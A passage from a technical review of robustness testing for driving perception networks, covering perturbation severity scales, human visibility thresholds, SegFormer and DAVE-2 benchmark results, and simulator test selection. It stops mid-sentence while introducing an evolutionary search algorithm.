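The same fog at "level 3" leaves almost twice as much contrast in the first version as in the second.

### Comparing level 3 across perturbations

Becker and colleagues measured how far real severity scales diverge. They applied ImageNet-C's perturbations to ordinary photographs and compared each result with its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared pixel error and falls as the damage grows. Another is LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look, which rises with the damage. At level 3 they found:

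| Perturbation | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.402 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.311 |
| Pixelation | 24.5 | 0.227 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 0.083 |

Blur and saturation have the same PSNR, but the LPIPS of blur is almost five times as high. Fog does more damage than noise by PSNR but less by LPIPS. Some severity scales do not rise steadily. For example, the saturation change had an LPIPS of 0.112 at level 1, higher than at level 3.

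These are ImageNet-C's settings, and PerturbationDrive's differ. Its highest levels should be easier to compare across perturbations, since level 5 of every static perturbation lies just below the point where people can no longer make out the scene. The lower levels have no such common reference point. The 2025 benchmark still averages its results over all five levels, so a perturbation's rank can depend on how its levels were spaced. Comparing levels of a single perturbation is safer, provided the damage increases with each level.

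The spacing of the severity levels also affects later tests. Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbations by running each at five levels on ten roads, for a total of 2,450 scenarios. An evolutionary search then uses each perturbation's rank as a number when it looks for combinations of road and perturbation that make the car fail. Different severity levels could change the ranking used in the search.

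### Thresholds measured on people

A larger and more systematic experiment could replace the judgement of a few assessors. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change which does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's either. They measure the visible change as

Δv = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δv is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 when nothing useful is left. This takes account of the picture as well as the setting. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while the same adjustment to a bright one can wash the car out.

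About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 0.2 seconds each and said whether they contained a car. For each of eight transformations, the researchers collected five answers on each of 1,000 altered images, and the same number on the originals. They sorted the altered images by Δv and used a statistical test to find the value at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that value was 0.84. A network should therefore be as accurate on frosted images with a Δv up to 0.84 as on clean ones.

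The check on the network is strict because a network fails if the data cannot rule out a loss of accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper confidence limit is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.45 points. Since this is above zero, Hu and colleagues conclude that the network does not meet the requirement, although the data do not establish that its accuracy fell.

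These thresholds can't be copied into a driving test, because they depend on the images and the task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, and for JPEG compression 0.60 instead of 0.94. People could still detect a car in defocused photographs up to a Δv of 0.98, but that doesn't mean they could have used those photographs to steer. A driving version would have to show road scenes and ask which way to steer. With 5,000 answers per perturbation and 0.2 seconds of viewing per answer, all 32 perturbations would take about nine hours of viewing, plus the time people need to answer. That seems reasonable for a benchmark that others will reuse.

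Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 7,718 participants and 14 perturbations. They give up fixed levels and average the network's accuracy a(v) over the whole range of visible change:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv.

By their count, ImageNet-C's five levels cover only 33% (motion and glass blur) to 59% (brightness) of this range. Almost all of its Gaussian noise images have a Δv above 0.5, so they are of little use for testing mild noise. This gap was enough to change which of two networks performed better. People responded similarly across four kinds of noise and across five kinds of blur, so testers may be able to measure just one threshold for each group.

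However, VIF works only for changes to pixel values, and Shen and colleagues say that geometric changes need another measure. Their method therefore cannot determine how much translation or scaling is fair.

### Severity in physical units

An engineer who has to decide whether a car may drive in fog needs a different scale. "Level 3" corresponds to no weather report, but visibility distance does. Meteorologists commonly set the limit of visibility where 5% of the light still gets through. Under the haze model this gives

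V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β.

If half the light survives 50 metres of fog, β is about 0.014 per metre and the visibility is about 216 metres. A tester could then set the visibility to 400, 200, 100 and 50 metres and compare the level at which the system first fails with the operational design domain. Adding such fog to an image requires the distance to every pixel, which simulators can supply.

The 2026 vehicle study comes close to this for the laser scanner. Its fast weather model keeps a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), so with α = 0.02 per metre, it keeps 67% of points at 20 metres and 37% at 50. But the paper uses α only to set severity and does not link its levels to measured visibility.

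Illumination could provide a similar unit for darkness, and exposure time could provide one for motion blur. Zigzag lines and phase scrambling have no physical counterpart to measure, so a human threshold is still the better scale for them. Engineers can also combine the two scales, using visibility distance to judge whether the car is likely to meet the condition and the human threshold to judge whether a driver could have coped with it.

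### The time limit on a laptop and in a car

In a driving test, the software must alter each frame before the next one arrives. If it falls behind, the network steers by old images, and the car may leave the road because of the delay. The two simulators run at 20 and 30 frames per second, which allows 50 and 33.3 milliseconds per frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the shorter limit to both. They timed 250 runs of each perturbation on 240×320-pixel images, using a computer with an Apple M1 processor. Most perturbations took less than 10 milliseconds, and only zoom blur exceeded the limit, at 95.6 milliseconds.

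The limit assumes that the driving network takes almost no time. If the network needs 15 milliseconds and runs after the perturbation, only about 18 milliseconds remain for perturbing the image. The team also left zoom blur out of the segmentation tests, which was unnecessary because recorded images have no deadline.

More perturbations fail on the car. The 2026 vehicle study reports that five of 42 camera perturbations exceed 33 milliseconds on average, although its own list contains 41:

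| Perturbation | Average time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 290 |
| Fog | 288 |
| Phase scrambling | 124 |
| Poisson noise | 48 |
| Rain | 40 |

The car's computer has a recent Intel processor and an NVIDIA RTX 5080 graphics card, so weak hardware is unlikely to explain the increase. Larger images probably account for part of it, since the driving network's frames measure 800×503 pixels before cropping, about five times as many pixels as in the laptop test. Fog, phase scrambling and Poisson noise all met the limit on the laptop.

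As a result, the team could not test the standard fog and rain perturbations while driving, though drivers meet both regularly. Rain and phase scrambling were also among the seven perturbations with the largest average steering errors on recorded images. The exclusions are due more to how the software computes these effects than to the effects themselves. A uniform haze needs only one multiplication and one addition per colour value, which should easily fit within 33 milliseconds. The researchers did write faster approximations of snow, rain and fog for the laser scanner, for which some snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per scan.

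## Testing the perception component on recorded images

These time limits don't affect a component-level test. In the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer in four steps:

1. Run the network on a clean image and score its output.
2. Apply one perturbation at level 1 and run the network on the altered copy.
3. Score the new output against a reference.
4. Repeat for the other four levels, then for every perturbation and every test image.

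The 30 perturbations included saturation changes in both directions, so each test image had 155 altered copies.

### Scoring one image

The reference in step 3 can be the true labels or the network's own output on the clean image. PerturbationDrive supports both, and the team used true labels for SegFormer.

Suppose 20 pixels of a small image show road. On the clean image, the network marks 20 pixels as road and gets 18 of them right. The true and predicted regions share 18 pixels and together cover 20 + 20 − 18 = 22, so the IoU is 18/22, or 0.82. On a noisy copy, the network marks 16 pixels and gets 12 right, which gives 12/24 = 0.50. The relative degradation is the share of the clean score that the perturbation removes:

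D = (IoU on clean − IoU on perturbed) / IoU on clean = (0.82 − 0.50)/0.82 ≈ 39%.

Without labels, as with the driving clips from Aher, the tester can only compare the two outputs with each other. If they have 14 pixels in common, their IoU is 14/(20 + 16 − 14), or 0.64. At least two of those 14 pixels are not road, since the noisy output contains only 12 correct ones. The network misclassified these pixels in both outputs, but the IoU still counts them as agreement.

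The usual score for street scenes is the mean of the IoU values for all classes, so each class has equal weight, however few pixels it covers. Missing every traffic light can therefore lower the score about as much as missing the road.

### SegFormer on Virtual KITTI

The test images came from Virtual KITTI, a set of 21,260 computer-rendered frames that recreate five real drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues took a pre-trained SegFormer and trained it further on scenarios 01, 02 and 06 in clear weather, for 10 passes through the data. They tested it on scenario 20, also in clear weather, where it reached a mean IoU of 0.66 on unaltered images. For each perturbation they computed the mean IoU at every level and reported the average, highest and lowest of the five values. A selection of the results, with the loss at the worst level calculated from them:

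| Perturbation | Average IoU | Best level | Worst level | Loss at worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample pairing | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 68% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 56% |
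| Motion blur | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 12% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 15% |
| Cutout | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 9% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2% |

The average shows how much accuracy the network loses across all strengths, counting each level equally. It doesn't estimate the loss on a real road, because nobody has measured how often a car meets each level, and thin haze is presumably more common than fog that nearly hides the road. The accuracy at the worst level shows whether the output becomes useless at any strength people can still cope with, and it depends heavily on where the assessors set the maximum.

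Poisson noise, false colour and phase scrambling have the same average score, but the network's score at the worst level of phase scrambling is only about two thirds of its score at the worst level of the other two. Fog is a more extreme case. Its five scores average 0.56, but without the worst score of 0.29, the other four average about 0.63. Fog therefore lowers the score by an average of roughly 5% at four levels and by 56% at the remaining one, so testing only a middle level would probably have made it look nearly harmless. Impulse noise lowers the score more evenly across levels. Without its best and worst levels, the other three still average about 0.41.

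Of the 31 variants, 14 lowered the average score by 0.02 or less, and white balance did not lower it at any level. For SegFormer, this contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that all the perturbations expose failures at both component and system level. The paper's discussion more accurately reports that white balance and the graphic patterns had little or no effect.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. All the test images recreate one drive, so many of them resemble each other. The paper's standard deviations measure the spread between severity levels, not how much the score would vary if the team trained the network again. With the mildest fog or snow, the network even scored 0.67, slightly higher than on the clean images.

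Results can also depend on how a perturbation is implemented. When SegFormer's developers tested its largest version on Cityscapes, artificial snow halved the score. In this study, it lowered the score by 3% on average and 15% at worst. The two teams used different images, snow filters and severity scales, and neither result is a general figure for SegFormer in snow.

### Why noise costs more than overlaid shapes

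Average scores for the noise family ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, while the five graphic patterns all scored between 0.63 and 0.66. The benchmark did not test why the two groups differ, but several explanations are plausible.

Part of the difference may be due to area, since Gaussian noise changes almost every pixel and a zigzag line changes only the pixels it covers. If the lines cover 2% of the image and the network mislabels every covered pixel but no others, the share of correct pixels falls by at most two percentage points. The drop may be smaller, because the true label under a line on the road is still "road", which the network can infer from the surrounding pixels.

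Noise also creates false edges. Neighbouring pixels of smooth asphalt have nearly equal values. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 gives the difference between two neighbours a standard deviation of 30√2, or about 42. A network that relies on fine detail then detects small edges all over the road. Brightening every pixel by 20 does not change these differences unless some values reach the maximum. The contrast perturbation, which the paper describes as an increase, makes real edges stronger.

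*COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for detecting camouflaged objects, explains a similar pattern in a similar way. Changes in brightness and contrast preserve the spatial structure of the image, and the networks' internal normalisation cancels part of them. All four networks kept about 97% of their clean score under fog, while Gaussian noise lowered one network's score from 0.734 to 0.566, a loss of 23%. Motion blur did even more damage in that benchmark, although SegFormer lost only about 5% to it on average. Camouflaged objects may differ from their background mainly in fine texture, which blur removes, whereas a blurred road is still a large grey area.

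The severity scale also affects this result. People can see through a lot of noise, so the assessors' limit probably allowed very strong noise. If so, the result shows where SegFormer falls furthest behind human vision, but not that noise destroys more information than lines do. The rendered training images may also have contributed. They contain no grain from a real camera sensor, so the last stage of training did little to teach the network to ignore it.

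None of these explanations accounts for every result. Sample pairing did as much damage as impulse noise, though it blends image regions and adds no grain. Speckle noise and JPEG artifacts belong to the noise family but averaged 0.58 and 0.59. A tester could separate the effect of area from that of false edges by using the random masks in PerturbationDrive to add Gaussian noise only to a random set of pixels, equal in area to the zigzag lines. If SegFormer still performed well, area would be the better explanation.

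### Larger comparisons of segmentation and detection networks

Testers of object detectors, which draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, adopted the ImageNet-C approach early. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied it in a benchmark subtitled "Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming". The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. A box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold. A box 100 pixels wide that lies 20 pixels too far to one side but is otherwise correct has an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75. Many benchmarks average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a perturbation can lower the mAP by displacing boxes even when the detector still finds every object.

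Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv10-m, a fast detector, this way on 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection. They applied 59 perturbations at five levels each, producing almost 1.5 million altered images, a number that would be hard to match in driving tests. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four detectors, including YOLOv10-m, on COCO images with mixed perturbations. The mAP of all four fell steadily as severity rose. Perturbations from robustness benchmarks generally did more damage than those designed to study perceived image quality, so how robust a detector appears depends partly on which set of perturbations is used.

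The broadest comparison comes from researchers at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations, which include adversarial attacks as well as common perturbations. The team applied the common perturbations only at severity 3. Their main measure is

GAM₃ = the lowest score of a network under any perturbation at severity 3.

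The "generalization ability measure" (GAM) uses the worst result across perturbations at a fixed level, whereas the worst score in the 2025 benchmark is taken across the levels of a single perturbation. A network that handles 14 perturbations well but fails on the fifteenth gets a GAM₃ near zero. The team reports that its conclusions stay the same when it uses averages instead.

Transformer models were clearly more robust than most convolutional models, for both segmentation and detection. SegFormer, whose performance fell in the Munich experiment, is therefore one of the more robust types of network. Model size helped less than the choice of architecture. Even InternImage, among the most robust segmentation models, scored far lower on perturbed images than on clean ones.

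Newer networks have improved faster on clean images than on perturbed ones. Better clean scores tend to go with better robustness, but the paper is inconsistent about how closely: its summary table lists a strong correlation for segmentation, while the text reports only "some correlation". The team also compared results on Cityscapes with those on ADE20K, a collection of varied everyday scenes. Clean scores on the two sets agreed well, but GAM₃ scores agreed only weakly. Developers of driving systems should therefore be wary of choosing a robust network from tests on general photographs.

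All 61 detectors had very low GAM₃ scores, mostly because of a few perturbations that use the depth of the scene. The detectors failed almost completely under depth-based fog and two kinds of depth-based motion blur, but scored reasonably under most other perturbations. Average results on flat and depth-based perturbations correlated strongly, so the team suggests that testers can usually skip the more resource-intensive depth-based set. That seems safe for ranking detectors by average score, but it would have missed the worst failures in the study, which involve conditions that cars regularly encounter.

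### Driving networks in snow and darkness

Two papers from 2026 report how driving perception deteriorates level by level. *RESBev* (2026) covers networks that turn camera images into a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. It proposes an add-on to make them more robust, and tests four of them with and without it. Without the add-on, they achieved these IoU scores, in percent, under artificial snow:

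| Network | Clean | Snow 1 | Snow 2 | Snow 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 40% |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 69% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 62% |
| LSS | 33.0 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 69% |

SimpleBEV scores highest of the four networks on clean images, but BEVFormer scores higher than it at the mildest level of snow. Clean scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between two particular networks, even though they are generally linked to robustness.

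The table also reveals a weakness of relative degradation. GaussianLSS loses a smaller share of its clean score than SimpleBEV and so looks more robust, yet SimpleBEV is more accurate at every level of snow. It has the larger loss only because it starts higher. Corruption error, a measure that *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) applies to laser-scanner networks, avoids this by comparing a network's remaining errors with those of a baseline network:

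CE = Σ (1 − IoU) / Σ (1 − IoU of the baseline), with both sums over the severity levels.

With LSS as the baseline, BEVFormer has a corruption error of 0.80, SimpleBEV 0.92 and GaussianLSS 0.94, where lower is better. This ranks SimpleBEV ahead of GaussianLSS but doesn't show how much either network's performance changed in snow. To show both the ranking and the change, a tester has to report the clean score next to the perturbed one.

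Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, darkened Cityscapes images and added noise at three levels. The mean IoU of their segmentation network fell from 77% to 73%, 48% and 26% at the successive levels. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, brightness changes barely affected SegFormer. The added noise may explain much of the difference, but Cheng and Li did not test darkness and noise separately.

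They also list scores for each of the 19 classes, which the 2025 benchmark paper does not. At the darkest level, one class still scored 82%, while another had dropped from 88% to 0. If the columns follow the usual Cityscapes order, these classes are road and bus, and the score for pedestrians fell from 78% to 38%. A system that only keeps its lane might still find the road in such an image, but one that has to brake for a bus would probably fail to detect it.

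### From a segmentation score to a driving error

A component-level test can show which perturbations degrade a network's output, at what strength and by how much. Developers can repeat it after every change to the network and see at once whether anything has got worse. But the test score is not enough to predict what the car would do.

If the road is 400 pixels wide in one row of an image, a network that marks a region of the right width but 40 pixels too far to the left gets an IoU of 360/440, or 0.82. A network that misses 73 scattered road pixels but makes no other errors gets 327/400, also 0.82. A planner could easily fill the scattered gaps, but if it aimed for the middle of the displaced region, it would steer towards a point 40 pixels off, and the car could drift out of its lane.

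Cheng and Li also gave the same degraded images to vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, and asked whether it was safe to drive on. The quality of the answers correlated only weakly with the segmentation scores. Cheng and Li present this as a study of how segmentation errors spread to later reasoning, but the vision-language models received only the images, not the segmentation output, so the result shows only that different models fail on different images.

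Testing a steering network on recorded images gives an error in degrees, which relates more directly to the car's motion than IoU does. But a five-degree error lasting one frame may hardly move the car, while the same error over two seconds could take it off the road.

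## Testing the whole driving system in simulators

For the driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained one DAVE-2 network in each of two simulators, using recordings of a human driver on randomly generated roads. The Udacity simulator models a full-size car, and Donkey Car models a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car. They then ran each network on ten hand-designed roads, ranging from straight to winding. With unaltered images, both networks completed all ten.

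### The loop and its measures

A perturbed drive repeats four steps:

1. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera.
2. PerturbationDrive intercepts the frame, alters it and passes it to the network.
3. DAVE-2 outputs a steering command and a throttle command.
4. The simulator moves the car according to these commands and renders the next frame from the new position.

The perturbation and its severity level stay the same for the whole drive.

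A drive fails as "out of road" if the car leaves its lane, and as "out of time" if the car has not finished after 200 seconds. The success rate is the share of drives that reach the goal. The completion rate is the share of the route the car covered before it failed or finished. If a car leaves a 200-metre road after 20 metres on one drive and after 180 metres on another, both drives count as failures, but their completion rates are 10% and 90%. The paper shows completion rates only in small bar charts, so its numerical results are success rates.

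For successful drives, the team also reported the driving time and the jitter. Their jitter measure is the rate at which the cross-track error (the sideways distance e between the car and the centre of its lane) changes, divided by the lane width w. Over a whole drive, this amounts to

jitter = average of |change in e| / w.

If the lane is 4 metres wide and the car moves 10 centimetres sideways between two measurements, that step contributes 2.5%. The paper does not give the time between measurements, so these percentages are useful only for comparisons within the benchmark. A car that drives steadily one metre off centre has no jitter. Doubling the speed along the same wavering path doubles the jitter, because the car makes the same sideways movements in half the time.

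### How DAVE-2 drove on perturbed images

The failure counts are consistent with 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator, one for each combination of road and severity level, so a success rate of 86% means seven failures. With increased and decreased saturation counted separately, there were 33 variants and 1,650 drives per simulator. The table shows a selection of these variants and splits failures into out of road and out of time.

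| Perturbation | Udacity success | Road / time failures | Donkey Car success | Road / time failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20% | 29 / 11 | 64% | 18 / 0 |
| False colour | 24% | 38 / 0 | 82% | 5 / 4 |
| Snow | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% | 2 / 0 |
| Histogram equalisation | 52% | 6 / 18 | 74% | 13 / 0 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 / 0 | 90% | 5 / 0 |
| Phase scrambling | 56% | 19 / 3 | 46% | 21 / 6 |
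| JPEG artifacts | 66% | 1 / 16 | 98% | 1 / 0 |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 11 / 5 | 46% | 0 / 27 |
| Scaling | 70% | 5 / 10 | 46% | 15 / 12 |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 2 / 5 | 98% | 0 / 1 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 / 1 | 52% | 17 / 7 |
| Poisson noise | 100% | 0 / 0 | 98% | 1 / 0 |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 0 |

Across all 33 variants, the car failed 426 times in Udacity and 244 times in Donkey Car, for average success rates of 74% and 85%. Translation caused the most failures in Udacity, but it may not be a fair test because it may change the correct steering. The same doubt applies to scaling, one of the three worst perturbations in Donkey Car. False colour and snow don't change the correct steering, and they caused the car to fail on at least 70% of drives in Udacity.

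Nine variants (eight by the paper's count) each caused at most four failures in either simulator. Poisson noise caused one failure in 100 drives and zigzag lines caused none, so the claim that every perturbation exposes failures doesn't hold for driving either.

Poisson noise still changed how the car drove. The average driving time fell from 97 to 50 seconds in Udacity and from 102 to 52 seconds in Donkey Car. Since almost every drive succeeded, these averages cover the same roads, so the car must have gone nearly twice as fast. Jitter rose from 2.8% to 9.4% in Udacity and from 2.5% to 9.0% in Donkey Car. Doubling the speed could explain twice as much jitter, but jitter more than tripled, so the steering probably also became less steady. The success rate doesn't reflect the change in speed, though a supervising driver would certainly notice it.

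Under Gaussian noise, successful drives in Udacity took about as long as on clean images, but their jitter was 44.8%, about 16 times the clean value, so higher speed cannot explain the increase. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, shows why testers should check speed before interpreting such measures. Earlier evaluations had found a strong trade-off between driving score and comfort, but it was no longer detectable when models were compared at matched speeds.

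Small differences in success rate mean little. For 50 independent drives, 43 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 93%. The uncertainty about other roads is probably larger, because these drives repeat each road five times and so are not independent.

Repeating a drive can also change its outcome, which software testers call flakiness. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. Udacity and Donkey Car may be more or less reliable than CARLA, but the benchmark ran each combination only once, so its results don't show how many of the failures would recur.

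The average also does not show how failures relate to severity. The 54% success rate under fog could mean that the car completed every road in thin fog and hardly any in thick fog, or that it failed on the same difficult roads at every fog density. An engineer would set very different operating limits in these two cases. The paper lists a standard deviation for each success rate, but the values reach 258, which is impossible for percentages between 0 and 100. They therefore cannot be used to tell which case occurred.

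### Leaving the road and running out of time

Road departures made up about three quarters of all failures in each simulator. False colour in Udacity, for example, led to 38 road departures and no timeouts. With increased saturation in Donkey Car, the car never left the road, but it ran out of time on 27 drives because the network gave too little throttle. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute most road departures to the lane-keeping function, which steers, and the timeouts under scaling and saturation to adaptive cruise control, which sets the speed.

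This division is a little too neat, since too much throttle can also take a car off the road. On a bend of radius R, a car at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of

a = v²/R.

On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, a car needs a lateral acceleration of 3.3 m/s² at 36 km/h and 13.3 m/s² at 72 km/h. Ordinary tyres can't provide 13.3 m/s² on dry asphalt, so at 72 km/h the car would slide off even if the network steered perfectly.

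The driving times suggest that this might have happened in Udacity. Successful drives took 33 seconds on average under snow and 41 under false colour, against 97 on clean images. Some of the reduction may come from selection, because if the car fails on the long, winding roads, only the short, easy ones count towards the average. Poisson noise almost doubled the car's speed without causing any failures, so that increase alone was not enough to make the car leave these roads. Snow may have made the car faster still. A tester could check whether speed caused the departures by repeating the snow drives with the speed held at its clean-image value. Any remaining departures would be due to steering.

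In the Udacity simulator, the split between successes and timeouts is uncertain for translation and scaling. A drive is supposed to fail after 200 seconds, but the reported average time for successful drives is 324 seconds under translation and 221 seconds under scaling. Either the team applied the limit differently in some tests or the time column measures something else.

Success rates also count both kinds of failure as equally bad. A car that stops in a live lane can cause an accident, but its driver can press the accelerator. When a car swerves off the road, the driver may have less than a second to react. In very thick fog, slowing down a lot could be the right decision, even if the car misses the time limit as a result.

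### Why the two simulators disagree

Under false colour, DAVE-2 completed 24% of drives in Udacity and 82% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the simulators' vehicle dynamics. Udacity simulates friction between the wheels and the road, so the car can slide and may take time to recover from a bad command. Donkey Car uses a kinematic model, which computes the car's new position directly from the commands and its current movement, so a brief steering error should be easier to correct.

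That explanation fits the overall totals but not the individual perturbations. If Udacity's car were simply harder to control, most perturbations should cause more failures there. But contrast caused 5 failures in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car, and scaling, increased saturation, phase scrambling, cutout and dotted lines also caused more failures in Donkey Car. Across all 33 variants, the correlation between the failure counts in the two simulators is only about 0.35.

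Another possible explanation is that the tests used two different networks, which the team trained separately on images of different virtual worlds. One network may have learned to recognise the road mainly by its colour and the other mainly by its edges, in which case false colour would disable only the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that using different models threatens the validity of their results. The same perturbation can also have a larger effect in one virtual world than in the other. For example, increasing the saturation hardly affects a grey scene but can change a colourful one considerably.

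The rival explanation seems more convincing for the reversals, while vehicle dynamics may help explain why Udacity had more failures overall. The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations, because the simulator, graphics and network all change together. PerturbationDrive could help test them with little effort by running each network on recorded frames from its own simulator. If the Udacity network made much larger steering errors under false colour than the Donkey Car network, vehicle dynamics could not be the cause, since the car doesn't move in such a test. Training several networks in each simulator would also show how much the success rates vary when only the network changes.

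Simulators can give different results even without perturbations. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran a lane-keeping model on the same 70-metre road with three bends in Udacity, Donkey Car and a third simulator, BeamNG. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two, so Udacity isn't always the harder simulator.

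Sorokin and colleagues propose running each candidate test in several simulators and giving priority to tests on which the simulators agree. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, the other simulators confirmed an average of 47% of the failures they found. Searching with several simulators raised this to 70%. Many failures found in a single simulator are therefore likely to be specific to it. But whether the simulators agree doesn't establish whether a real car would fail. For example, a skid on a fast bend can occur only in a simulator that models tyre grip, so this method could discard a real danger as an artefact.

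### Other driving networks under noise

DAVE-2 is a small network from 2016, and larger ones might cope better. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested five recent end-to-end models on ten Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, first with clean images and then with Gaussian noise at severity 5. Their main measure is CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

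| Model | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy | Success, clean to noisy | Routes with collisions, clean to noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 70% to 40% | 20% to 40% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 60% to 10% | 20% to 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 40% to 20% | 30% to 70% |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 30% to 30% | 50% to 70% |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 20% to 20% | 60% to 70% |

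All five models scored lower with noise, but by very different amounts. SparseDriveV2 lost half its driving score and fell from second place to fourth, while TCP-traj lost 4% and rose from last place to second. That small loss does not make TCP-traj a safe choice, since it completed only two of the ten routes successfully even with clean images. Each route accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate, so small changes are not meaningful, but SparseDriveV2's fall from six successful routes to one is harder to dismiss.

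These figures are not directly comparable with DAVE-2's 86% and 98% under Gaussian noise, because those are averages over all five levels on simpler roads, while Fang and colleagues used only the highest level and routes with other traffic. Comparisons among the five models also need care. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a model's planned path into commands, can hide a model's inability to correct its own drift, and that it affects some models much more than others. Where a test uses that controller, the change in a model's score between clean and noisy images is better evidence of robustness than the model's rank.

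The driving score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested driving models in a corridor that two parked cars had made too narrow to pass. A model that drove through and touched the cars averaged 52.2, while the models that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. On noisy images, a more cautious model could therefore lose more points than a reckless one.

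Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, corrupted the camera, the laser scanner or both on 36 longer CARLA routes. They tested TransFuser, a network that combines the two sensors, three times on every route. Its driving score was 32.1 with a corrupted camera, 36.4 with a corrupted laser scanner and 24.5 with both. The comparison includes no clean runs, so it doesn't show how much the corruption lowered the score. The standard deviation between runs was about 7, so the gap between the camera and laser scanner scores could be due to chance.

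With a corrupted camera, TransFuser still covered 85% of the route on average, but infractions reduced its score by more than half. Tao and colleagues observed that low light and motion blur tended to make the car drive off the road, while a partly blocked sensor led to collisions. On one dark route, the network classified the gravel beside the road as drivable, and the car left the road at a bend. The 2025 benchmark has no category for collisions, so it could have detected that the car left the road, but not that a blocked sensor led to collisions with other road users.

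### Choosing which tests to run

The 1,650 drives in the Udacity simulator would take about 44 hours if each lasted as long as the average clean drive. Leonhard and colleagues' PerturbationDrive therefore offers two ways to choose which tests to run.

The greedy procedure starts each perturbation at a low severity and raises it until the car fails or completes the highest level. If the car first fails in fog at level 3, the software skips levels 4 and 5 and moves on to the next perturbation. Level 3 is then the estimate of the mildest fog that causes a failure. The 2025 results cannot have come from this procedure, because it would record at most one failure per perturbation on each of the ten roads, and translation produced 40 failures in Udacity.

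Stopping at the first failure makes sense only if stronger perturbations are also harder to drive with, which isn't true of every severity scale. Flaky simulations cause a further problem. Suppose each drive has a 5% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. If the car can really handle levels 1 to 4, the chance that the procedure stops too early is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

Repeating each drive several times would reduce this error but use up some of the time saved. Bulat and colleagues handle a similar problem more carefully. They vary one measured factor, such as the width of a gap, and estimate the value at which a model has a 50% chance of passing without contact. They also give an interval that reflects the variation between runs. A tester could do the same with fog and report the severity at which the car fails on half of its drives.

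The greedy procedure keeps the roads fixed, so it can miss a failure that needs both a particular bend and a particular perturbation. Search-based testing looks for such combinations. Each test in PerturbationDrive's search consists of four numbers: the number of turns in the road, their average curvature, the type of perturbation and its severity. An evolutionary algorithm called NSGAII-DT then works as follows:

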